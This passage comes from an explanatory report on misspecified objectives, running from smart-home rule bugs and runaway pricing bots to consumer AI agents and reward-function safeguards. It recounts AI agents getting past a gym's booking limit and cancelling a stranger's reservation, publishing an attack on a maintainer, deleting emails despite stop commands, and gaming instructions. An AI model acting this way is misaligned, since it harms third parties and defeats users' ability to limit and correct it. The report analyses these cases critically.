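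People who delete a model can keep the grader or examples they used to train it, and reuse them in their next project or pass them on to others. The five reward functions in Unsloth's default maths task came from one person, whom the tutorial calls only "Will". Everyone who clicks "Run all" without changing them trains a model using his criteria for a good answer.

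## What goes wrong in no-code automation?

A trigger-action rule performs a fixed action when its trigger occurs. It doesn't search for ways to reach a goal, so it can't learn to exploit a reward as a learning system can. For example, a learning system that earned a point each time it lit the hall after the front door opened might find a way to make the door open repeatedly. When a trigger-action rule goes wrong, its author either wrote something other than what they meant or didn't anticipate a situation, often an interaction with another rule.

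*Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces* (Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner, 2019) collects nine classes of mistake from earlier research. Some users program the lights to come on at 6 pm but forget to program them to go off. Others program the porch light to go off at 11 pm but leave out the condition "and I am home", so they come home later to a dark porch. In January 2019, none of the eight commercial platforms that Palekar and colleagues checked, including Zapier, prevented all nine. Software can't recognise the porch mistake from the rule alone, because somebody might want the light off at 11 whether or not they are home.

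All of these mistakes count as misspecification under the broad definition. Ordinary programming errors can be told apart from misaligned objectives by how the rule's author would respond to a plain description of exactly what the rule does. If the author would say "that isn't what I meant", as the owner of the dark porch would, the mistake is a programming error. The objective is at fault if the author agrees with the description but the results are still bad.

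### Moments and lasting conditions

Many programming errors in these rules involve time. In *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*, Huang and Cakmak (2015) distinguish events, which happen at one moment, from states, which last. "The door opens" is an event and "the door is open" is a state. Palekar and colleagues describe a user who wants an email whenever they get to work on time and writes "if I arrive at work and it is 9 am". If the software treats both parts as events, it sends the email only when the user arrives at exactly nine.

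The opposite confusion can be more expensive. Suppose a rule orders a pizza if its owner is within a mile of a pizza shop. If the software keeps checking the owner's location, it will order one pizza after another until the owner leaves the area. The example comes from *How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury et al., 2019), a study in which 153 people saw a series of ready-made rules, half of which contained one of ten kinds of bug. Most kinds of bug made it harder for people to predict what a rule would do.

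*Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development* (Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues, 2022) tested whether better wording helps. Thirty psychology students with no programming experience read six smart-home scenarios and answered questions about what the rules would do. Half of each student's rules used "if" for everything, and the other half used "when" for events and "while" for states. The students answered 64% of the questions correctly with "if" and 79% with the more precise words. Each student also saw one buggy scenario in each format. Nine of the 30 got the "if" version right, barely more than the seven or eight expected from guessing among four answers, while 17 got the more precise version right. The students' average confidence was around 4 out of 5 in both formats.

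*Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible*, a study of 85 non-programmers, found that people liked "when" for events, but that the word may be no better than "if" at helping them tell events from states.

Many automations are too simple for this to matter much. Blase Ur and colleagues collected 1,590 smart-home programs from more than 300 online workers, and Zancanaro and colleagues report that 78% of the programs needed only one trigger and one action. Another 17% needed several triggers, and these are the ones where people have to combine events with states.

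### Spotting and repairing bugs

Recognising a bug in finished rules is also difficult. In *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), 273 American smart-home users read a definition and an example of a suspicious pattern, then picked which of four programs contained it. For some patterns, they repeated the task with a second set of programs. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

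| Pattern | Correct, first set | Correct, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Loop: rules keep triggering each other | 81% | 47% |
| Conflict: rules may do opposite things at once | 51% | 48% |
| Delay: a rule ignores how long an action takes | 52% | 15% |
| Chain: one rule sets off another | 37% | – |

The drop for loops suggests that people can recognise one loop and miss the next. Although 58% of people called the chain pattern easy to understand, only 37% found it. In McCall and colleagues' example of conflicting rules, a man sets his door to lock at 7 pm and unlock when he arrives home. If he gets back at 8, he may expect the first rule to lock the door behind him, but it won't run again until the next evening.

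Only 31% of people said they would always want to avoid loops, and 41% said the same about conflicts. Some of the others may have had a use for these patterns, and some may not have understood the danger from a short description.

People can recognise that a rule is faulty and still fail to fix it. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), 30 people spent a total of 84 hours fixing rules in a simulated house. Ten of them worked without any debugging help, as most users of real platforms do. In each of four tasks, at most two of these ten fixed the problem completely. Five did in the fifth and easiest task, which only required changing a time. The ten people confused the roles of "if", "while" and "then" in 21 of their 50 sessions, and none of those sessions ended in a complete fix. Some added "while the clock is 10 pm" to a rule, expecting it to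 run at ten as well, but the rule then almost never ran.

Programming experience helped only slightly, and chance could explain the difference. It also led some people to look for a feature the system didn't have. In one task, a garage door sometimes stayed open, and seven people, six of whom had programmed before, gave up because they wanted a loop that would check a sensor repeatedly. The system didn't offer one, but the task could be solved with a single rule that closed the door when the sensor stopped detecting something.

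### Recipes that send data to the wrong place

The web service IFTTT, short for "If This Then That", lets users share their rules, called applets (formerly recipes). In *Security & Privacy Flaws in End-User IoT Programming*, Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues labelled every trigger and action by who could see it or set it off. They flagged rules that passed private information to a wider audience, or that let a less trusted source control a more trusted action. A rule that uploads every new iPhone photo to a public Flickr page has the first problem, because it would also publish a photo of the owner's passport. A rule that posts a Facebook status whenever somebody tags the user in a photo has the second problem, because other people can set it off.

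Of 19,323 different applets, 17% had only a privacy problem, 23% had only a control problem and 10% had both, so half were potentially unsafe. These figures are based on what could happen with each applet, without information about who was using it or how.

Cobb, Surbatovich and colleagues (2020), in *How Risky Are Real Users' IFTTT Applets?*, repeated the analysis on 732 applets that 28 people had actually installed. An updated version of the method flagged 57% of them. But after looking at what each applet was for, the researchers judged that just over 3% could do harm by leaking information and that 8.6% carried a serious risk of somebody else controlling them. The rates may be higher among ordinary users, because Cobb and colleagues recruited from home-automation forums. The most privacy-minded users may also have dropped out, since the main reason people gave up was that they didn't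 want to install the program that collected their rules.

The passport photo is a programming error, since hardly anyone would agree to a rule described as "publish everything I photograph". Cobb and colleagues also found a problem that the automatic method wasn't designed to catch: many applets monitored family members, friends or neighbours who used or walked past a device and may not have known they were being monitored. The owner of a doorbell may want it to log every visitor, so correcting the owner's understanding of the rule wouldn't remove this side effect of the objective.

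### Two rules that raise each other's prices

Rules can also go wrong in combination, even when each author would be happy with their own. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes what happened when a member of Eisen's biology lab tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*. Two Amazon sellers, profnath and bordeebook, offered new copies and priced them automatically. According to UPI (2011), profnath set its price once a day to 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and a few hours later bordeebook set its own to 1.270589 times profnath's.

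Both rules made commercial sense. Profnath wanted to undercut its rival slightly. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* repeats Eisen's guess that bordeebook didn't own the book and would have had to buy a copy elsewhere to fill an order, so it needed a margin.

If B is bordeebook's price, one round of both rules gives

B_next = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × B ≈ 1.268B

The price therefore rises by about 27% a day. With any two multiples a and b, the price after n rounds is

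Bₙ = B₀(ab)ⁿ

It grows without limit if ab is greater than 1, stays the same if ab equals 1 and shrinks towards zero if ab is less than 1. Since profnath undercut its rival by only 0.17%, any markup by bordeebook of more than about 0.17% would have made prices climb. Other pairs of rules lead to different results:

| Profnath's rule | Bordeebook's rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 × rival | 1.270589 × rival | Rises 27% a day, without limit |
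| 0.75 × rival | 1.270589 × rival | Falls about 5% a day, towards zero |
| 0.9983 × rival | rival + $20 | Approaches $11,765 |
| rival − $1 | rival − $1 | Falls $2 a day until something stops it |

In the third row, the price stops changing when B = 0.9983B + 20, so B = 20 / 0.0017, or about $11,765. A fixed margin prevents unlimited growth but still leads to an absurd price. The price would take years to get close to that level, and a seller who checked after a week would see it rising by only about $20 a day.

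The prices could also keep climbing only because neither rule had a maximum price and no other price interrupted the cycle. If profnath's software had followed the cheapest rival, a third seller who priced a new copy by hand at $50 would have kept profnath just below $50 and bordeebook at about $63. But the book was out of print, and only these two sellers had new copies.

The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18, 2011. Reaching that from an ordinary price of about $135 would have taken 51 days, so the sellers probably didn't notice for weeks. According to Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million*, someone at profnath then noticed and cut the price to $106.23, after which bordeebook's rule automatically set its own to $134.97. UPI instead reports that Eisen thought an Amazon worker had probably corrected the prices by hand. Changing a price doesn't change the rule that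 sets it, so if profnath's rule had stayed on, its next price would have been $134.74 and the climb would have begun again.

Both sellers used the other's price as a proxy for what the book was worth, and the proxy failed once that price was a multiple of their own. Each seller would probably have accepted a plain description of their own rule, so this wasn't a simple programming error. The objective was bad even though neither program searched for a way to exploit it.

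### Adding a language model that chooses the next step

In n8n, a builder can add an "AI Agent" step to a workflow, connect it to a language model, give it a list of tools and write an instruction in plain language. Zapier sells similar agents. The builder still decides what starts the workflow, but the model chooses what happens next. Such an agent has less freedom than a consumer agent that plans a whole task from an instruction, but unlike a fixed rule, it compares options.

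Suppose the shop that sold Ana her kettle builds a workflow for complaints. When one arrives, the model can look up the order, send a reply, offer a discount, issue a refund or forward the message to the owner. The instruction is "Resolve complaints as quickly as possible". A model could meet this instruction by refunding everybody, and may do so because refunds are quick. The owner would have agreed with the instruction when writing it, so this is a misaligned objective. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found language models gaming their instructions in customer service tests, so the risk isn't limited to models that a hobbyist has trained.

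The workflow is also much harder to test. If the model has five tools and can use them up to four times, it can choose from 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 780 sequences of actions, and rewording a complaint may change which sequence it chooses. Checks on where data can go also become less precise. Surbatovich and colleagues could label an applet by its one trigger and one action, but a model could pass anything it reads to any tool that sends messages. Because the model reads the complaint before choosing, the wording of a stranger's email can influence whether the shop pays out.

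Zapier (2026) reported that on January 5, its AI services had intermittent errors for about nine hours, including "potential inaccuracies in Agent results". According to an update copied in IsDown's *Outage in Zapier* (2026), agents kept running when the sources they relied on for information failed. A fixed step that can't find a customer's order number will usually stop with an error, but a model can write a confident reply without it. After another fault on June 18, Zapier couldn't rerun the agent tasks from two periods totalling about three hours. Both faults were in the service, so better instructions from the builders wouldn't have prevented them.

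A model can also give wrong answers when the service is working. RapidFlow Automation's *What happens when your AI agent breaks at 2 AM*, a newsletter for people who build such workflows, points out that software that retrieves documents by relevance may rank a two-year-old price list as highly as yesterday's. A document's relevance is then a poor proxy for its accuracy.

Other reports, like those about the Rocket League bot, concern misuse. Cisco Talos' *The n8n n8mare* describes attackers who used n8n in phishing emails between October 2025 and March 2026. Well-documented cases in which a builder's badly worded instruction caused the harm are hard to find. Small businesses have little reason to publish them, and a customer who receives a refund by mistake is unlikely to report it.

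## What goes wrong when people give goals to consumer agents?

Unlike the model in an n8n workflow, a consumer agent may be able to use a whole computer, while its user often gives it a single sentence typed into WhatsApp. That sentence leaves out much of what the user wants, so the model has to guess the rest.

### From a text message to an action

Suppose an OpenClaw user types "Book me into Thursday's morning class". According to the programming site freeCodeCamp, OpenClaw converts the message to a standard format and queues it, because it processes the messages in a conversation one at a time. It then assembles the model's input, which, according to OpenClaw's *System prompt*, combines the user's instruction files with OpenClaw's own sections on topics such as tools and safety.

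The model responds with either a message to the user or a request to use a tool, such as a web browser. OpenClaw carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then makes its next request. Booking a class might take twenty of these rounds, and the user may see only the final message.

The user in this example wrote 37 characters of the objective. By default, the instruction files can add as many as 60,000 more, and many users never edit the templates.

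OpenClaw's own sections also push the agent to finish. Under the heading "Execution Bias", the model is instructed to continue until the task is done or something blocks it, and to recover when a tool gives a poor result. This is sensible when a web page fails to load, but a model could also treat a full class or a booking limit as an obstacle to get around. The safety section is a short reminder not to seek power or bypass oversight, and the documentation describes such text as advisory.

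### What the default rules leave out

The November 2026 version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, which contains the default operating rules, lets the agent freely do anything the user asked for, including sending messages and posting in the user's name. The agent should ask first about public or outbound actions that the user did not request. A July version was stricter and required the agent to ask before anything left the machine and whenever it was uncertain. The newer rule depends on what counts as a request. For example, someone who asks for a place in a full class has arguably asked for whatever it takes to get one.

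The default rules protect the user's private data, files and money. They don't cover following a website's rules or avoiding harm to other people. Whether an agent avoids such harm therefore depends mostly on the model's training.

A rule the user did write may also fail to reach the model. By default, OpenClaw shortens any instruction file longer than 12,000 characters. When an agent hands part of a task to a helper agent, the helper receives AGENTS.md but not SOUL.md. If a user writes "never contact my landlord" in SOUL.md, the helper doesn't get that instruction.

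Some agents act without being asked. OpenClaw wakes its agents about every 30 minutes to check email, do maintenance or contact people, according to Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University. Krebs on Security (2026) says OpenClaw takes the initiative based on "its understanding of what you want done". One of Bau Lab's agents, Mira, emailed everyone in the lab to introduce itself before anyone told it to stop. An introductory email does little harm, but an agent whose goal doesn't specify whom it may contact could also write to a user's customers or former partners.

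### The gym in Melbourne

In April 2026, Andrew Bird of Melbourne wanted a place in a gym class that often fills up. He already used OpenClaw, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, for emails, his calendar and restaurant bookings, according to a BBC story that SigmaLive carried under the title *AI agent hacks gym to secure pilates class spot*. He asked the agent to book the class.

The security writer Bruce Schneier (2026), in *AI Genie in the Wild*, quotes the Australian broadcaster ABC's account of what happened next. Minutes later, the agent reported that it had found a way to book Bird into classes several weeks ahead, far beyond the gym's limit. Bird was also fourth on the waitlist for a class later that week, and he asked if the agent could move him to the top.

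The agent replied that it had tried cancelling the booking of the person in first place and that "it actually went through". Bird was now third. He told the agent to undo the cancellation, and it answered, "Bad news — I can't add them back." According to Men's Fitness, that person would have had to rejoin at the back of the queue. Bird then had the agent write an email to the software provider about the weakness, and he approved the email before it went out.

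The booking software had an ordinary weakness: it didn't properly check whether users were allowed to make certain changes. Anyone with some technical skill could have exploited this, but few people would bother to do so for a pilates class.

The agent could have met Bird's original request honestly by waiting until booking opened and then acting quickly. His question about the waitlist was different, because someone in fourth place can move to first only if the three people ahead leave the list or drop behind. Anything the agent did would therefore probably be at somebody's expense. One reader of Schneier's blog wondered why Bird was alarmed at getting what he had asked for.

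Bird says he had no intention of cancelling anyone's place, and "Is it possible?" can be just a request for information. But an agent with tools may answer such a question by trying the action. A programmer would normally test a cancellation on an invented customer, but Bird's agent used a real one, so the test did the same harm as a deliberate cancellation. The agent also hadn't made sure it could reverse the change.

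Australia's cyber-security agency, ASD (2026), cited the incident as an example of the risk of specification gaming. The cancellation fits that term well, because it moved Bird up the list in a way he didn't want. The early bookings fit it less clearly, because an agent can do what its user wants and still break the rules that protect everybody else. Bird already knew that the agent had got round the gym's limit when he asked it for more help, this time with the waitlist.

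### How far to trust the gym story

Bird is head of AI at Affinda, according to Men's Fitness. ACS, Australia's professional association for computing, says Affinda sells AI products to other businesses. An AI company can benefit from a story about a powerful agent even if the agent misbehaves. Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system* says some stories of this kind feel like a marketing stunt.

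The original account was a post on Affinda's website, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*. Bird later removed it without explanation and declined to be interviewed by the BBC. He wrote in the post that the agent "could cancel" other members' reservations, but he didn't describe it cancelling one. The claim that it did comes from the ABC report, which quotes the agent's messages. The software provider told the ABC that it didn't discuss specific security matters. Someone seeking publicity would be unlikely to delete the post, but the deletion doesn't confirm the story either.

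An experiment by the security company Aikido makes the story more plausible. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) describes how Aikido built an imitation booking site with similar weaknesses, connected it to an April version of OpenClaw running the same model as Bird's, and held ten conversations modelled on his. The researchers never told the agent to exploit a weakness.

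The agent got round the booking limit in nine of the ten conversations, in five of them after the first message. It cancelled another customer's reservation in two. Getting round the limit therefore seems typical of this setup, while the cancellation happens occasionally. Ten conversations are too few to give a precise rate, and two out of ten is consistent with a true rate between about 3% and 56%.

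Even a rate of 20% would be hard for a careful user to discover. A user who tried the agent three times would have about a 51% chance (0.8³) of never seeing a cancellation. In Hungry Thirsty, participants could miss the hard case because the software placed the food at random. Here the agent may behave differently from one attempt to the next even when the website and the request stay the same.

Aikido ran the model with reasoning turned off, and expected that more reasoning would have led to more refusals. The result also covers only one model and one invented website. It shows that a model could cancel a stranger's booking, but it doesn't prove that Bird's agent did.

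### MJ Rathbun and the rejected code

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small change to make the library faster, in response to a task labelled as suitable for newcomers. Willison (2026) recounts that Shambaugh rejected the change, which had clearly come from an AI. The account replied with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice.

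An OpenClaw agent named MJ Rathbun wrote the post, which was about 1,100 words long and contained obvious factual errors. The agent later published an apology, but the original post stayed up.

The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on The Shamblog, reproduces the operator's statement and the agent's SOUL.md file. The operator described the project as a kind of social experiment. The agent's task was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and submit the fixes. It also had instructions to schedule its own reminders and to blog frequently, so that the operator could read about its work without receiving messages.

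The operator says most of their messages were five to ten words long. When the agent reported that somebody had commented on its code, a typical answer was "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the attack or reading the post before it was published. After the agent reported the angry reaction, the operator told it to "act more professional" and left it running for another six days.

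### Reading the instruction file as an objective

Rathbun's SOUL.md begins with a description of the agent as important and "a scientific programming God!" Another line is "Don't stand down", followed by advice not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. The file also includes instructions to have strong opinions and support free speech. None of this mentions attacking anybody, and a writer whom Shambaugh quotes calls it "a very tame configuration".

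In the matplotlib discussion, the agent had submitted code and a person had rejected it. The file had instructions for responding to opposition but none for accepting a maintainer's decision. It included the phrase "If you're right" but gave the agent no way to check whether it was right. The operator had also asked for frequent blog posts, which gave the agent a place to continue the argument.

A July 2026 version of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md* includes advice to be careful with emails, tweets and anything public, but Rathbun's file has no such line. Several lines in Rathbun's file closely match the stock prompt in OpenClaw's personality guide. Both include "Brevity is mandatory" and allow swearing "when it lands". If the stock prompt existed in February, much of the file's tone came from OpenClaw rather than from the operator.

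But the file also had a section headed "The Only Real Rule", with instructions not to be an asshole or leak private information. Everything else was "fair game". A personal attack on a volunteer arguably broke that rule. This differs from ordinary specification gaming, where the system satisfies the written objective. The file's instructions conflicted, and the model followed the lines about standing firm instead of the rule ranked highest.

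Instruction files can draw this boundary more clearly. The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many free software projects, offers sample text for AGENTS.md that begins with "Do not publish." If a task requires sending something, the agent should write the text and let a person send it. This rule leaves much less for the model to interpret than "Don't be an asshole", although it is still only an instruction.

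### Did the agent act alone?

Shambaugh considered three explanations and gave each a probability.

| Explanation | Probability | Main reasons for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acted without direction | 75% | It worked around the clock, wrote faster than a person could, apologised and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered or approved the post | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent at any time and has published no private logs |
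| A person was posing as an AI | 5% | No such attack had happened before, and people often pose as bots on Moltbook, a social network for agents |

These figures are the personal judgement of Shambaugh, who was the target of the post, but he had useful evidence. The Shamblog reports that the account was continuously active on GitHub for 59 hours, from Tuesday evening to Friday morning. The post appeared eight hours into this period. The agent's writing also had the usual marks of AI text, while the operator's statement rambled and had spelling mistakes.

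This is strong evidence that no one typed everything by hand. It is much weaker evidence that the operator didn't send one short order, such as "write a post about him", because the agent would then have researched and written the post just as quickly. The main reasons to doubt such an order are the operator's word and the lack of an obvious motive. The agent wrote in comments that its guidance came after the incident, but these add little because in one of them it also wrote that it had deployed itself.

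Shambaugh's 75% estimate covers two possibilities. The operator may have written the combative lines, or the agent may have added them while editing its own file, which OpenClaw's starter text encourages. The misspelt "Your a scientific programming God!" looks human-written, but other lines read like a model's. The operator didn't know when the lines about standing down and free speech had appeared. Shambaugh thinks it most likely that the operator wrote some lines and the agent changed or added others, with nobody watching closely.

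For amateur design, this uncertainty matters more than the exact odds. Rathbun's operator couldn't say who had written the lines that probably did the damage. Saving a dated copy of the file each day would have answered that.

### 500 messages

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, began experimenting with OpenClaw at the end of January 2026. According to The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), he first had it send him a news summary every morning at 5:30, then gave it access to Apple's iMessage. The agent sent more than 500 messages to Boyd and his wife, and others to random contacts.

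Neither Boyd nor OpenClaw has published the exact cause. It could have been a program that kept repeating a step, a badly worded instruction or a model that misread its situation. A software fault is the most likely explanation, because hardly any instruction for a news summary would call for hundreds of texts.

The objective or the model is at fault, rather than the software, if the harm would still have occurred had the program delivered every instruction intact and carried out each action exactly once. With working software, Boyd's messages would probably have stopped at one or two, but Bird's agent would still have cancelled the stranger's booking.

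Boyd blamed the tool, calling it half-baked and saying it was released "way too early". Steinberger described OpenClaw as unfinished but denied that it came out too early. He said that security breaches in general came mostly from users who hadn't read the guidelines, and that OpenClaw was for "tech savvy people that know what they are doing". Boyd fit that description well, and has since changed OpenClaw's code himself to reduce the risks, which most users couldn't do.

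### The instruction that disappeared

The clearest software fault happened to Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta. In February 2026 she asked her OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her explanation of what happened next.

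The same request had worked well on a small test inbox. But a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and Yue's real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software replaces the older part of a conversation with a summary. She said the summary left out her instruction to wait.

A screenshot that Willison describes shows the agent running commands to delete emails in bulk, one of them with the note "Nuclear option". Yue asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01 and had typed "STOP OPENCLAW" by 6:03, but the agent continued. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini where it was working. The queue that handles one message at a time may partly explain why the agent didn't stop, since her requests would have had to wait until it finished the work already in progress.

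AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes the agent only as having attempted to delete emails, and it isn't clear how many Yue lost. The cause is not completely settled either. Somebody suggested that her instruction files might have encouraged the agent to be proactive. Yue replied that she had already deleted all the lines like that she could find, but might have missed one.

Yue's objective was better than most. It stated what she wanted and included a limit, and she had tested it. But she gave the limit in conversation, so the software could drop it when summarising. If she had put it in AGENTS.md, OpenClaw would have included it in the standing text that accompanies the conversation. Few users would know that an instruction is safer in that file than in the conversation.

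InfoQ's *OpenClaw 2.0 Releases with Simplified Setup and Collaborative Agents* (2026) lists memory and security among the changes in the new version, so this fault may not recur in the same form. The problem also extends beyond OpenClaw. The accountants' body ICAEW mentions a report from December 2025 that Antigravity, Google's tool for writing software with AI agents, had deleted everything on a user's hard drive.

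### What would have prevented each case

| Case | Clearer instructions | Better conduct by the model | Narrower access | Approval before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gym booking | Probably | Yes | Yes, if the agent could use only the site's normal buttons | Yes |
| Rathbun's post | Probably | Yes, if the agent acted alone | Yes, without a blog of its own | Yes |
| 500 messages | Unclear | Unclear | Yes, without access to iMessage | Yes |
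| Yue's inbox | No, unless they were in a file | Unclear | Yes, if the agent could read but not delete | Yes, if the software enforced it |

The table's answers are only probable, since nobody can rerun the original events. They suggest that better wording is unlikely to work as a general remedy. Bird could have told his agent to follow the gym's rules, but he would have had to think of it, and Yue gave the right instruction and still had a problem. Limiting the agent's access and requiring approval look most effective, partly because they work whatever the cause.

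Approval steps and limited permissions also make agents less useful. Approving twenty steps to book a class takes longer than booking it oneself, and an agent that can't send or delete anything is close to an ordinary chatbot. Such an agent can still find flights or draft replies, so a security writer whom The Shamblog quotes goes too far in arguing that OpenClaw is "only useful when it's dangerous". But users who want to stop thinking about a chore have a reason to grant more access than the chore needs.

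Responsibility for these incidents depends on what each party could reasonably have been expected to do, rather than on what would have prevented them. A burglar is still at fault even if a lock would have prevented the burglary.

### The case against the model

Engadget asks whether Bird was supposed to request a class "without hacking anything or kicking anyone off of a waiting list". Nobody gives a human assistant such instructions, and no user could list every forbidden method. On this view, the model should have left the stranger's booking alone however the request was worded, because its maker is responsible for ensuring that it considers other people.

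The gym case supports this view unusually well. The agent noted in its message that the system had no checks on cancelling other people's reservations. It had therefore recognized the weakness and knew that the booking belonged to someone else, but it went ahead anyway. Anthropic had already warned, in a report on Opus 4.6 published before the model's release in February, that the model could be "overly agentic" and take risky actions without asking permission.

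A model can't always tell who is entitled to do what. A gym receptionist might have a good reason to cancel a customer's booking, and an agent that refused would be useless at the front desk. But that difficulty doesn't arise when a member asks to move up a waitlist. The model could have stopped and asked Bird, which would have taken him a few seconds.

The phrase "going rogue" doesn't settle whether a model should have seen that its user wouldn't want what it did. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told PBS that agents may go rogue when they take actions not explicitly outlined in their instructions. Taken literally, that covers nearly everything a consumer agent does, including choosing phone software for Béchard. Men's Fitness objects that Bird's agent didn't pick a gym at random, because a user gave it internet access and permission to act. That objection doesn't address what the model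 should have seen either.

### The case against the user and the tool

Rathbun's operator has the weakest defence. The agent sometimes reported comments before answering them, which gave the operator a chance to intervene, but the operator told it to stop asking. The operator also set up a public blog whose posts nobody checked before publication, and kept the agent running after it had harmed someone. The operator can reasonably answer a charge of malice by saying that no attack was intended, but this is a poor defence against a charge of negligence.

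Bird's position is less clear. He couldn't have expected a cancelled booking when he first asked for a class. But by the time he asked about the waitlist, he knew the agent would get around a limit, and he could have told it to change nothing without his approval. He told the ABC that he didn't beat himself up about it, though he took it as a warning to use the agent responsibly. Yue had taken more care than either of them, and it is hard to call her negligent, except for giving the agent access to an inbox she couldn't do without.

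The tool is partly to blame when it loses an instruction, ignores a command to stop or makes broad access easy. Ben Seri, a cybersecurity expert quoted by Fortune (2026), said of OpenClaw that "the only rule is that it has no rules". Its developers can reply that people choose it for that freedom, and that they openly document the limits of its safety text. That reply would be more convincing if OpenClaw were only an experimental project, but Steinberger wants his mother to use it.

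On the available evidence, the model's conduct explains most of the gym cancellation, the lack of supervision explains most of the Rathbun affair, and the software explains most of what happened to Yue and probably to Boyd. A lack of technical knowledge doesn't stand out as the cause of any of these cases, since Bird, Boyd and Yue all work with software or AI. This may be partly because journalists are more interested in an alignment director who loses control of her inbox than in an accountant who does.

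In all four cases, no second person had checked what the agent could do before it acted. Bird, Boyd and Yue were all working alone with private accounts. Rathbun's operator also made outside checks harder by switching between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. If the agent did write its attack unprompted, it isn't publicly known which company's model was responsible.

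## Can tools catch a bad objective before it is used?

A program that checks a reward function usually has only the function to work from, while a colleague can ask the author what it is for. A bad reward function can still be valid code, so most of the checks that researchers have proposed need extra information from the user, such as a choice between two behaviours or a second score. The free libraries that hobbyists use collect very little of this information.

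### What the libraries check now

Gymnasium strongly recommends that users run a function called `check_env` on every task they build. It takes a few random actions and checks, among other things, that the sensor readings have the declared format and that two runs with the same seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices) give the same readings and reward. Gymnasium adapted the function from one in Stable-Baselines3 (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.env_checker*), which requires the reward to be a number and includes a test that takes ten random actions and looks for infinite or undefined values.

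These checks can catch a reward that becomes infinite when a sensor reads zero. They would have passed every reward function in Hungry Thirsty, including the one that kept the agent at the water, because −1, 0.3, −0.35 and 1 are all valid numbers. Ten random actions also can't show what an agent will do after training.

TRL, the Hugging Face library for training language models, has equally loose requirements. A reward function only has to return a list of numbers, one for each answer. The first custom example in Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* gives longer answers more points. It is there to show the format, but someone could train a model with it. The model would probably learn to pad its answers until they reached TRL's default limit of 256 tokens (words or pieces of words).

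The June 2026 version of the same page also contains an accidental error. In one example, a model learns maths and programming together, with a separate reward function for each subject. The programming problems have the label "code", but the function that scores them looks for the label "coding", so no programming problem would get a score. A program can detect the missing scores without knowing what the author wanted, but it can't detect the problem with the length reward this way, because that function gives every answer a score.

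Unsloth sensibly advises users to check that their reward function works if their model isn't learning to reason. But a flawed reward function often produces a steadily rising score, which gives users no reason to check. The fixes Unsloth wrote for the timer trick protect only people who use its notebook or copy the fixes from it.

TRL's default settings also give users little to check. The library records the average score from each reward function and the length of the answers, but users have to change the settings if they want it to print answers or test the model on prompts kept out of training.

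### The penalty for drifting from the original model

One common safeguard limits how far training can move a language model from its original behaviour. The training program subtracts a penalty from the reward:

reward − β × KL divergence

The KL divergence measures how much the trained model's probabilities for its answers differ from the original model's, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty on that difference. TRL sets β to 0 by default, which turns the penalty off, and so does Unsloth, according to its *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation*.

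There are good reasons to set β to 0 by default. The libraries then don't need to load the original model for comparison, which saves memory on a gaming graphics card. Hugging Face also cites several studies that found the penalty unnecessary for this training method. But when β is 0, TRL doesn't record how far the model has moved from the original, so users can't see this by default.

Turning the penalty on would help with a flawed grader only if it were quite strong. In the textbook version, if training continues until nothing changes any more, the odds of one answer against another change by a factor of

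e^(difference in score / β)

Ana, the customer with the broken kettle, could get a useful reply or one that only thanks her for her question. Suppose the original model is 1,000 times as likely to write the useful reply, but the grader gives the empty one an extra point. With β at 1, that point multiplies the odds of the empty reply over the useful one by about 2.7, so the useful reply is still about 370 times as likely. With β at 0.1, it multiplies those odds by about 22,000, so the empty reply becomes 22 times as likely as the useful one. The developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used 0.001, which would slow the shift toward the empty reply but not prevent it.

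A β of 1 would hold back a real one-point improvement as much as a false one, because the penalty depends on how much the model changes, not on whether the change is good. The penalty also wouldn't have helped in Hungry Thirsty, where agents learn from scratch and have no sensible original behaviour to stay close to.

### Hints that can't create a loop

*Potential-based shaping* lets users give hints, in the form of rewards for intermediate steps, without creating a loop that the agent can exploit. The user writes a function Φ (phi) that estimates how promising each situation is. At every step, the program adds a bonus

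F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the situation before the step and s′ the situation after it.

The robot dog that earned a point for each step towards its basket could collect about 50 points by stepping forwards and backwards for ever. Suppose its owner now gives it one point for reaching the basket, and sets Φ to the number of steps it has come so far. With γ at 0.99, one forward step and one step back give these bonuses:

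| Step | Bonus | Value at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Forwards, Φ rises from 0 to 1 | 0.99 × 1 − 0 = 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Back, Φ falls from 1 to 0 | 0.99 × 0 − 1 = −1 | 0.99 × −1 = −0.99 |
| Total | | 0 |

Pacing now earns exactly zero. It still earned about 0.5 under the simpler fix of subtracting a point for each step back, because the dog gained each point one step before losing it. The γ in the formula corrects for that delay.

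The bonuses cancel in the same way on any route. In a task that never ends, their sum is

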